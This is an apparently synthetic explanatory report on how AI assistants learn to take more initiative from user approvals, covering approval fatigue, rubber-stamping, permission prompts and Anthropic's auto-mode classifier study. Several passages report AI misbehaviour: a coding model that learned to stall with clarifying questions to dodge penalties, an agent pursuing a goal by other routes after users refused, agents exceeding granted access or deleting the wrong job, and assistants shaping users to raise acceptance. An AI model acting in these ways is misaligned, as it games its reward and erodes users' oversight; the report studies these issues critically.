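# Rubber-stamped approvals, lasting grants of autonomy, and AI assistants that train users to accept more initiative

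## How an assistant learns initiative from what its user accepts

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering messages, booking meetings or editing code. Most assistants wait for a request, but a growing number also act without one. An assistant takes *initiative* when it does or proposes something beyond what the user explicitly asked for, or acts without asking first. Users have to answer pointless questions if it takes too little initiative, and end up with actions they never wanted if it takes too much. The right amount varies by person and task, so developers often let the assistant learn it, mostly from what the user doesn't reject or undo.

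Email is a good place to observe this. In August 2026 TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could now write and send Gmail messages. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies or forwards, but needs no approval to search or read. Users who tire of the requests can loosen the settings. OpenAI's ChatGPT can also watch an inbox, and the reviewer in TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went* had it draft replies for approval.

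Suppose an architect who runs a small office connects an assistant to her email and calendar. In the first week, it drafts an answer to every meeting request and waits for her approval. She reads the drafts, changes a few and clicks "send". By the third week, she changes almost nothing. In the fifth, the assistant starts sending routine answers itself ("Thursday at ten works") and adding the meetings to her calendar, and she doesn't object. In the eighth, a client asks to bring a delivery date forward, and the assistant agrees without asking her.

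Each draft came with a *permission prompt*, a request for the user to allow or refuse one specific action before it runs. Her clicks were *acceptance*, the observable response that lets an action stand, whether that is clicking approve, keeping an edit, or not objecting. Her silence in the fifth week therefore also counted as acceptance. She never gave a *standing grant*, a permission that covers future actions, such as "don't ask again", a rule that allows a whole class of actions, or a mode without prompts. But the assistant came to act with much the same freedom by generalising from her clicks.

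### The learning loop

The assistant proposes an action or takes it, and the user responds. Software turns the response into a label ("this was the right action here") or a reward (a number that training is designed to increase). An update then makes similar initiative more or less likely, or changes when the assistant acts without asking. The updated assistant makes the next proposal, and the process repeats.

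The design is much older than language models. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, built a mail agent and a calendar agent that stored each situation together with the action the user took in it. For a new message, the agent looks up the *N* most similar stored situations, predicts an action and computes how confident it should be:

confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / *N*

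Here *d*₁ is the distance to the closest stored situation in which the user took the predicted action, and *n*₁ is the number of close matches that agree with the prediction. *d*₂ and *n*₂ are the same measures for situations in which the user did something else. Suppose *N* is 5, the closest agreeing example is at distance 0.2, and the closest contrary one is at distance 1. With one example on each side, confidence is 0.8 × 2/5, or 0.32. Three more approved replies of the same kind raise it to 0.95 × 5/5, or 0.95.

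The agent offers a suggestion when its confidence passes the "tell-me" threshold. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and logs the action in a report that the user can inspect. If the architect's do-it threshold were 0.9, those three clicks would move her assistant from suggesting to sending. The agent stores approved actions in memory as new examples, which inform its later predictions. Maes and Kozierok let the user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so that someone could require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. Their published results came from simulated users, and tests on real people were only beginning. In the simulations, seven calendar agents learned to make mostly correct predictions over several months' worth of meeting problems.

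Six years later Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, put the decision on a different footing. His program LookOut read the email that a Microsoft Outlook user had just opened and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. Leave asking aside for a moment. Let *B* be the gain from acting, rather than doing nothing, when the user does want the service, and *C* the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected utility when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

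*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Asking is typically best when the assistant is moderately confident that the user wants an action. A needless question does less harm than a needless action, but when the user does want the action, taking it without asking is more useful than asking first. LookOut also kept learning by storing a message as relevant to the calendar if the user scheduled something within a set time after reading it.

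In Horvitz's rule, *p* is the probability that the user has a certain goal. Many later systems keep the form of the rule but replace *p* with the probability that the user will accept, which is easier to observe.

### One user's history, or everyone's

The agents of Maes and Kozierok learned from one person. Several recent designs still do, without retraining a language model for each user. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants*, keep simple counts of how often feedback marked an interruption as appropriate, and how often it favoured silence, at a given time of day and stage of an activity. They estimate the chance that an interruption is appropriate as

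(*N*₊ + *κu*) / (*N*₊ + *N*₋ + *κ*)

where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the two counts, *u* is this user's overall rate and *κ* sets how much weight that overall rate gets. For someone who welcomes one interruption in five, with *κ* at 5 for illustration, four welcome interruptions at the same hour move the estimate from 0.20 to 0.56. A handful of responses can shift behaviour a good deal. The full method adds similar counts for kinds of activity, and a decision threshold that adjusts to feedback. On a benchmark built on simulated users it beat the strongest baseline by 19.8 points of F1, a score that penalises both missed and needless interruptions.

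Other designs record what they learn as text. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that stores detailed rules learned from one user's behaviour, then condenses them into a short account of what the user is trying to achieve and when they want help.

An assistant should apply either kind of lesson only in the context where it learned it, and current systems are bad at that. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, point out that people seldom state how much autonomy they want. They show it through reactions, such as correcting the assistant or tolerating a shortcut, and someone who lets an assistant act freely at work may insist on approving any message to family. Li and colleagues ran assistants through 99 sessions with each of four simulated users. Assistants that retrieved past exchanges from memory were no better at picking the right preference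 than assistants with no memory. Those that kept memory in files did better, but they applied preferences outside the context in which the user had shown them. With that kind of memory, the architect's assistant would handle a note to her sister more freely because she had clicked to approve client emails.

The alternative is to retrain one shared model on the responses of many users. Each user's clicks then change everyone's assistant a little, and an assistant may take more initiative with one user because of what strangers accepted. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) combines the two approaches by first learning common preferences from simulated users and then adapting to each real user on the device. How much an assistant does with evidence ought to depend on where that evidence comes from. *Vision* (2026) gives the example of a home assistant that might dim the lights unasked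 if it has often seen this user want that in the same context, but should only suggest it when the situation is new. A system that uses only the predicted likelihood cannot distinguish these cases.

### Cursor's reward rule

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the model behind it handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor used the accepts and rejections to retrain it for everyone. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, written with two colleagues, explains the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

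0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. This is Horvitz's threshold with *B* at 0.75 and *C* at 0.25. The designers choose the threshold when they choose the two numbers; a penalty of 0.75 and a reward of 0.25 would have put it at 75%. Jain presents the rule as a simplification. The reward in actual use also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

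The model learns the 25% figure through training rather than having it programmed in. Cursor samples suggestions from the current version, checks what users did with them, and makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized ones less likely. This method requires responses to the version being trained, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before taking the next training step. Each round took an hour and a half to two hours.

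The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the opportunities to suggest stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the model mostly dropped suggestions that users would have rejected. Learning from acceptance can therefore make an assistant more restrained and doesn't always increase its initiative. However, the figures come from the company itself, and they measure acceptance, not code quality.

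The assistant shows restraint because of the penalty. Without it, showing a suggestion could never score worse than staying silent, so the best policy would be to suggest at every keystroke. The restraint also depends on users rejecting suggestions they don't want. If they start pressing Tab at everything, *p* rises above 25% everywhere and the same rule rewards constant suggestion.

A penalty can also make an assistant too cautious. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe Composer, a coding model that Cursor can retrain on user responses about every five hours. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

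### Acceptance as a stand-in for usefulness

Designers know that acceptance and usefulness differ, but they use acceptance because they can count it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2024) started with the programmer's time. A suggestion is worth showing if checking it, then editing it if accepted or writing the code if rejected, plus any waiting, takes less time than writing the code unaided. To compute that, a system has to predict checking time, editing time, writing time and the chance of acceptance. The team's best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variance, little better than guessing the median, and the other two times are even harder to predict, so the team was left with the chance of acceptance.

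They did have an argument for the substitution. Assume that a programmer who rejects a suggestion spends longer writing than one who accepts it spends editing. Then a suggestion should stay hidden whenever its chance of acceptance falls below

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

With 5 seconds to check, no waiting, 40 seconds to write and 10 to edit, the cut-off is 5/30, or about 17%. The result justifies staying silent when acceptance is unlikely, but it does not establish that whatever people accept is useful. Because checking time is in the numerator, the cut-off falls to zero when a user stops checking, and the formula counts the lost scrutiny as time saved.

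The method could have hidden about a quarter of the 168,807 suggestions that Copilot, GitHub's code assistant, showed to 535 programmers at Microsoft. The programmers had rejected 94.7% of that quarter. Predicted acceptance therefore works well as a filter for unwanted interruptions, at least in hindsight, but Mozannar and colleagues say that only a user study could show whether it makes programmers more productive. A minimal version of the method later went into Copilot.

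Acceptance works less well as a measure of quality. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and had a model rank the fragments by how likely programmers were to accept them. Once the prompt contained at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was just the first token (a word or piece of a word). A short fragment contains less to object to, so an email assistant optimized for acceptance might similarly drift towards brief, agreeable replies. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may account for part of the bias towards short fragments.

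Acceptance also depends on the user's state. In a smaller data set, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary usage logs lack such labels, so an assistant that learns from these logs cannot distinguish careful approvals from absent-minded ones.

An assistant should learn from its user's *endorsement*, which is agreement the user would give if attentive and informed, and would still give after seeing the results. The architect accepted the earlier delivery date only in the sense that she did not object to the email, which she had not read. When she finds out that her office cannot meet the date, it will be clear that she never endorsed it, but the loop will already have counted her silence as a success.

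Users can accept an assistant's actions without endorsing them in three ways. They may rubber-stamp, which means approving without a review that could have led to refusal, and the architect may already have been doing this by the third week. Standing grants may also pile up because giving one is easier or more frequent than withdrawing one, a process called the autonomy ratchet in this report. If the architect ticked "don't ask again" for meeting replies, that grant could still be in force years after she forgot it. Finally, an assistant that is rewarded for acceptance can gain by changing the user. *User shaping* is a change in the user's habits, beliefs or preferences that the assistant causes and that raises its measured success, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if the architect loses the habit of reading drafts and so accepts more of them, the measure counts her as more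 satisfied.

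## Why people approve without reviewing

By her third week with the assistant, the architect was approving almost every draft unchanged, either because the drafts had become good or because she had stopped reading them. Psychologists studied how people stop checking long before AI assistants existed. People pay less attention to a message they have seen many times, and they tire as a session goes on. They check a machine less if it has usually been right, and they overlook things that rarely appear. All of these add approvals to the log, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a break helps a tired reviewer but does little for one who trusts the assistant too much.

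### Repetition and tiredness

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Permission prompts encourage it because the same box appears in the same place with the same button, and usually nothing bad follows. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, recorded brain activity and eye movements while people looked at security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined over the week but recovered at least partly between days. In a second experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less over three weeks. The decline was much smaller for warnings that changed their appearance. A new look doesn't make a warning easier to judge or its reader less tired, so this suggests that repetition caused the decline.

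Programmers describe the same thing with *agents*, assistants that carry out many steps by themselves, such as running commands and editing files. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents. One had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval requests. To review a request properly, the user has to recall what the agent is doing, work out what the action would change, and decide whether they want that, whereas clicking "approve" takes almost no effort. One interviewee called reading every request exhausting, and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Habituation applies to familiar prompts and can carry over to the next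 day, whereas fatigue also makes people review unfamiliar requests badly. A long session produces both, which makes them hard to separate.

Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the alerts that an electronic records system showed to primary care clinicians. Clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. The team found no evidence that workload itself affected acceptance, or that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert over time. Tiredness doesn't explain this pattern well, and the clinicians seem to have been reacting to how many alerts contained nothing new.

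### The answer that clears the prompt

Clinicians who are tired of alerts dismiss them, because dismissing an alert takes one click and lets them continue the visit, while accepting it means doing what it recommends, such as changing a prescription or ordering a test. Users who are tired of an agent's permission prompts approve them instead, because approval lets the work continue, while refusal stops it and leaves the user to explain what they wanted.

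The same loss of attention thus produces opposite records in the two logs. A system that learned from them would send fewer messages in the clinic and take more initiative on the architect's computer, although nobody in either place had read the messages.

An agent may keep pursuing an aim after a user refuses its request. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it respected the limits behind the refusals. Agents often should look for an alternative after a refusal, but users have less reason to think hard about saying no if the agent may pursue the same aim another way.

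### Trust in a machine that is usually right

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely because it has usually been right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments in which people did one task by hand while watching an automated system for failures. Complacency appeared when the manual task competed with the monitoring for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to how people divide their attention. Someone who checks a reliable gauge a hundred times and finds nothing wrong will start to look elsewhere, which is usually a sensible use of attention.

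Users of AI agents are nearly always in this position. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no experiment of its own, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, as the architect does when drafts come in while they are designing a building.

An experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, suggests that trust returns quickly. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent on six programming tasks. In two tasks the agent produced correct code. In two it made an error that caused automatic checks to fail, and in the other two it made an error that the checks missed. Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that the checks missed, even though the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

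Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single good result may have cancelled the effect of the failure, as one would expect if participants had become complacent. The difference remained after correcting for task difficulty, but its size is very uncertain, and the second figure comes from only six people. Over the whole session, participants caught hidden errors about as often after a visible failure as before one.

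In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers caught more errors, but people with more experience of agents did no better. Learning the outcome may have helped. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35, though practice could explain part of that rise. Participants were accepting finished work and had no permission prompts to answer, so the experiment is closest to the architect's fifth week, when replies went out and she didn't object.

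### Errors that seldom occur

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. A person who keeps finding nothing gives up each search sooner, often before reaching the target. The volunteers weren't relying on a machine or doing a second task, so this effect is distinct from complacency.

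A good assistant puts its reviewer in a position similar to a luggage screener's, because almost everything it proposes is fine, though the percentages from luggage screening don't carry over to permission prompts. If they did, a reviewer checking a thousand requests, half of them wrong, would stop 465 of the wrong ones and let 35 through. If only ten were wrong, she would stop 7 and let 3 through. The better assistant still does less damage overall, but its reviewer catches a smaller share of its mistakes, and nearly all of the safety comes from the assistant being right in the first place.

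### Prompts that nobody could judge

Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if it leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated damage. The team judged that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, which is a standing grant, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports falling into both groups.

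In most of the 105 reports, no prompt appeared, so careless clicking is only a small part of what they describe. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts push people into switching prompts off. That is plausible, but the reports can't establish it because they include no comparison with users who received fewer or clearer prompts. They also can't show how often such damage happens, because people don't publish reports of sessions where nothing went wrong.

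Some approval prompts make it hard to tell what a command will do. In one report, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. A command that builds a program can start a script hidden in a downloaded component, and that script can read the user's private keys. Long commands are no clearer. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, made the edit and searched the result. It also included an option not to be asked again about the editing tool.

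Sometimes the command is easy to read but has the wrong target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt for that deletion would look like exactly what the user had requested. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) lists what a conventional prompt leaves out: the details of the action, the policy that applies to it, the agent's earlier actions, and the combined effect of the steps.

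Someone who approves such a prompt is rubber-stamping but isn't necessarily careless, since they have no grounds for refusing. Similarly, the architect could read every word of the email reply that moves the delivery date forward and find nothing wrong, because the prompt doesn't show her office's work schedule, which the new date conflicts with.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest experiment on permission prompts for AI agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. In auto mode, a *classifier*, a second model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, handles approvals instead. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode, and cited the experiment as one reason.

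A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment set up for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

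The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
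| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The *reflex rate* is the share of unendorsed actions that a user approves anyway. If the testers would not have endorsed any of the clearly dangerous commands on reflection, their reflex rate was 86.4% (910 of 1,053). They would also have added little as a second line of defence. In the table, blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

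Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. We would expect such a drop from approval fatigue. But testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands before a long run of prompts could have worn them down, so something other than fatigue during the session must explain those approvals. The testers may have arrived already used to such prompts, and each of them saw only one planted command among many ordinary ones. They may also have felt that nothing was at stake.

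That last possibility is the most serious doubt about the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a dangerous command in a test environment couldn't damage anything they owned. A programmer whose own files were at risk might review commands more carefully. Being observed could have made the testers more careful, or more focused on finishing the task. The 86.4% figure is good evidence that people can approve at this rate, but weaker evidence of how often programmers do so in their own work.

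The figures on session length may also reflect differences between people with long sessions and everyone else. Only people with long sessions can see the planted command after 50 prompts, and they may click faster or have tasks that call for more commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to make the swap. A cleaner test would give everyone a long session and place the dangerous command early for half and late for the rest.

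The comparison with the classifier also depends on the kind of command. Those in the study were clearly dangerous, but real mistakes often aren't. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier flagged the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic also warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off switching to it. The 1,053-person study compares the classifier with people as they behaved in that test, which is a much lower standard than careful review.

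Anthropic designed the comparison, chose the commands and published the result, and it had a product change to justify, which is a reason to want a replication. But the gap was 75 percentage points, so only a very large bias could reverse the order. In October 2026 Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, though the data were specific to Claude Code.

Anthropic also studied real work. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These users had their own projects at stake, but they had also chosen their mode. Anthropic recommends personal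 review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have contained riskier work. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show the overall rate of harm in either mode.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. The company takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show that people are clicking by reflex, because an attentive user would approve just as often if the assistant were nearly always right.

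We can't judge how carefully users review requests from their approval rate unless we also know how many requests they should have refused. If 3 in every 100 requests are unwanted and the user refuses only those, the approval rate is 97%. If 22 in every 100 are unwanted and the user refuses 13.6% of those, as the testers did, and nothing else, the approval rate is still about 97%. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise reflect better models or less careful users.

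The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so people who click through prompts can evidently still say no. Nearly everything that dulls attention to a command prompt is weaker for a plan. Plans appear less often, come before the work starts, and describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users also disagree with plans often enough that they expect to when they read one.

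The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention, because a plan leaves more to disagree with than a command that lists the contents of a folder, and rejecting a plan often just means asking for changes. A fair comparison would require an experiment that puts the same bad action in a plan for some users and in an approval prompt for others, then counts how many in each group notice it.

### People outside the software industry

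An independent experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to the architect's situation. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed eleven actions that were necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, 34 people decided on every action, spending about eight seconds on each. They approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions, while 94% of the necessary ones went ahead.

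Yan's participants blocked 60%, far more than the testers' 13.6%, and the causes above would lead us to expect a difference in that direction. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, 7 of which deserved a refusal, and the participants had no other work to do. But the people, tasks and stakes also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed. Some participants may also have approved actions because they wanted them. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that item, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from about 40% to 32.4%.

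A second group reviewed only ten actions, seven of them overreach, because a model had already approved eight harmless ones. This group approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the group that saw every action. It should have done clearly better if the main problem were the number of prompts or the rarity of overreach. Perhaps these participants assumed that the model had already removed anything bad. The result suggests that reducing the number of prompts doesn't automatically restore attention, although a session of 18 actions is too short to test fatigue.

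The clearest sign that people approve actions they don't endorse comes from a third group, which set general rules before the day began. These participants marked example actions as ones the assistant should do freely, ask about first, or never do. During the day, 56 of the overreaching requests that reached them matched an example that the same person had marked "never" minutes earlier, when no assistant was waiting for an answer. They approved 24 of the 56. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the request in context, and none risked real money or real messages.

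### What practitioners say they do

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 31.8% described complacency, saying they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times.

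Much of this inattention is selective. About three quarters check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Quickly approving harmless requests to save attention for dangerous ones is reasonable, and it could produce a 97% approval rate without much loss of safety. But it works only if people can tell the two apart at a glance. The routine-looking commands that Zhong and colleagues collected would seem harmless at a glance, and so would a polite email that commits the architect to an impossible date.

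People are describing their own behaviour here, probably flatteringly. The survey skipped the permission questions for anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which may have excluded some of the least attentive users. Self-reports were also of limited use in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants seemed to have some sense of how hard they had looked, since they rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they caught the hidden error, but their confidence in the result was almost unrelated to whether it was correct.

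Time pressure can override good habits. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future.

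## What an assistant can infer from an approval

Even if repeated clicks don't prove that a user wants more autonomy, each approval is still evidence of something. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives its weight. Suppose the architect's assistant has to estimate whether she endorses a certain kind of action, such as moving a meeting when a client asks. It starts with the odds, which are the probability that she does divided by the probability that she doesn't. It then multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio* of each response. For an approval, that is

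(chance that she approves if she endorses the action) / (chance that she approves if she does not)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The denominator is her reflex rate, so the more often she approves actions she doesn't endorse, the weaker each approval is as evidence that she endorses the action.

### The weight of one click

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so the reflex rate was 86.4%. The experiment didn't measure how often people refuse actions they endorse. If that rate is 1%, to take an illustrative figure, one approval multiplies the odds of endorsement by 0.99/0.864, or about 1.15, which raises a 50% probability to 53%. Ten approvals, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by about 3.9 and raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

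The result depends heavily on the assumed catch rate. If the assistant's designers think users catch 80% of bad actions, each approval multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.20, or 4.95, and the same ten approvals multiply them by nearly nine million, which amounts to near certainty. Designers rarely write down a catch rate, but if they store every approved action as a correct example, they are in effect assuming that users catch every bad one.

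A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval. The chance of a refusal is 13.6% for a bad action and 1% for a good one, so a single refusal multiplies the odds against endorsement by 13.6, and it takes about 19 approvals to cancel it. The multiplier depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If people refuse 5% of the actions they endorse, perhaps because the moment is wrong, a refusal multiplies the odds by only 2.7, which is still a much larger shift than an approval produces. An assistant should therefore reduce its initiative quickly after a refusal and extend it slowly after approvals. Wang and colleagues' counting formula doesn't do this, because it gives favourable and unfavourable responses the same weight.

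### Ten clicks from one person

Multiplying the ratio ten times assumes that missing one bad action doesn't make the same person more likely to miss the next, which is doubtful for ten approvals in one sitting. Ten approvals multiply the odds by 5.8 at the 17% catch rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session, but by only 1.5 at their later rate of 5%.

Differences between people weaken the evidence further. In the extreme case, 13.6% of people catch every bad action and everyone else catches none. The average catch rate is unchanged, and ten approvals from ten different people still multiply the odds by 3.9. But any number of approvals from one person can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.864, or about 1.16, because a person who doesn't read the requests will approve all of them. Real users probably fall somewhere between this extreme and all having the same catch rate. Anthropic's data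 can't show where, since each tester saw only one planted command.

The testers were also looking at clearly dangerous commands, whereas most of an assistant's mistakes are merely unwanted. An unwanted but polite email is less alarming than a command that deletes a database, so the architect might catch it less often. But she knows her own clients, and may spot a wrong email more easily than a programmer spots a harmful line of code. In Yan's experiment with everyday errands, users approved 94% of necessary actions and 40.3% of overreaching ones. At those rates, an approval multiplies the odds that an action was necessary by about 2.3, and a refusal multiplies the odds that it was overreaching by about 10. Catch rates vary with the user and the kind of request, so an assistant that uses a rate from a different setting may badly overestimate or underestimate how often its user catches mistakes.

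### One acceptance rate, two causes

An assistant could try to estimate the reflex rate from its own log, but acceptances alone don't contain the answer. Let *e* be the share of proposed actions that the user endorses and *a* the reflex rate, and assume for simplicity that the user accepts everything they endorse. Then

acceptance = *e* + *a*(1 − *e*)

The log records only the acceptance rate, which doesn't separate endorsement from reflexive clicking. A user who accepts 28% of suggestions may endorse all of those and never click by reflex. The user could also endorse 10% and accept a fifth of the rest by reflex, since 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.28, or endorse nothing and accept 28% of everything by reflex. A million clicks would measure the 28% very precisely but still wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. The acceptance rate sets only an upper limit on endorsement.

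The same goes for trends. Suppose a team sees acceptance rise from 28% to 40% and takes it as good news. The assistant may have become much better, with endorsement rising from 10% to 25% while the reflex rate stayed at 20%. But acceptance would rise by the same amount if the user had become less careful, with the reflex rate rising from 20% to 33% while endorsement stayed at 10%.

This matters as soon as acceptance decides what the assistant does. The user who endorses 10% and accepts 28% clears the 25% threshold in Jain's simplified account of Cursor's reward. Each suggestion earns an average of 0.03, whereas if only endorsed suggestions earned the reward it would lose 0.15. In general, a suggestion clears a threshold *t* when endorsement exceeds

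(*t* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If the threshold *t* is 25% and the reflex rate *a* is 20%, a suggestion qualifies with endorsement of just over 6%. If the reflex rate is above 25%, every suggestion qualifies, including those that nobody wants.

Some filters may respond directly to a user's clicking habits. Jain and his co-authors report that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found such a filter in GitHub's Copilot. It computed a score from 11 inputs, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's team guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, accepting a run of suggestions absent-mindedly would probably have made the next one more likely to appear.

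The difficulty extends beyond this formula. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that no method can learn both how a person chooses and what the person values without further assumptions, a point for which it cites earlier work by Mindermann and Armstrong. Separating *e* from *a* requires information from outside the log, such as how the user responds to an action already known to be wrong.

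### When asking is worth the interruption

If approvals carry so little information, it is less clear why an assistant should ask for them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a game between a person and a robot that is considering one action. The robot can take the action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to get her the best result, but it is uncertain about *U*. If π(*U*) is the chance that she allows an action worth *U*, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

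Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the expected value, given what the robot believes.

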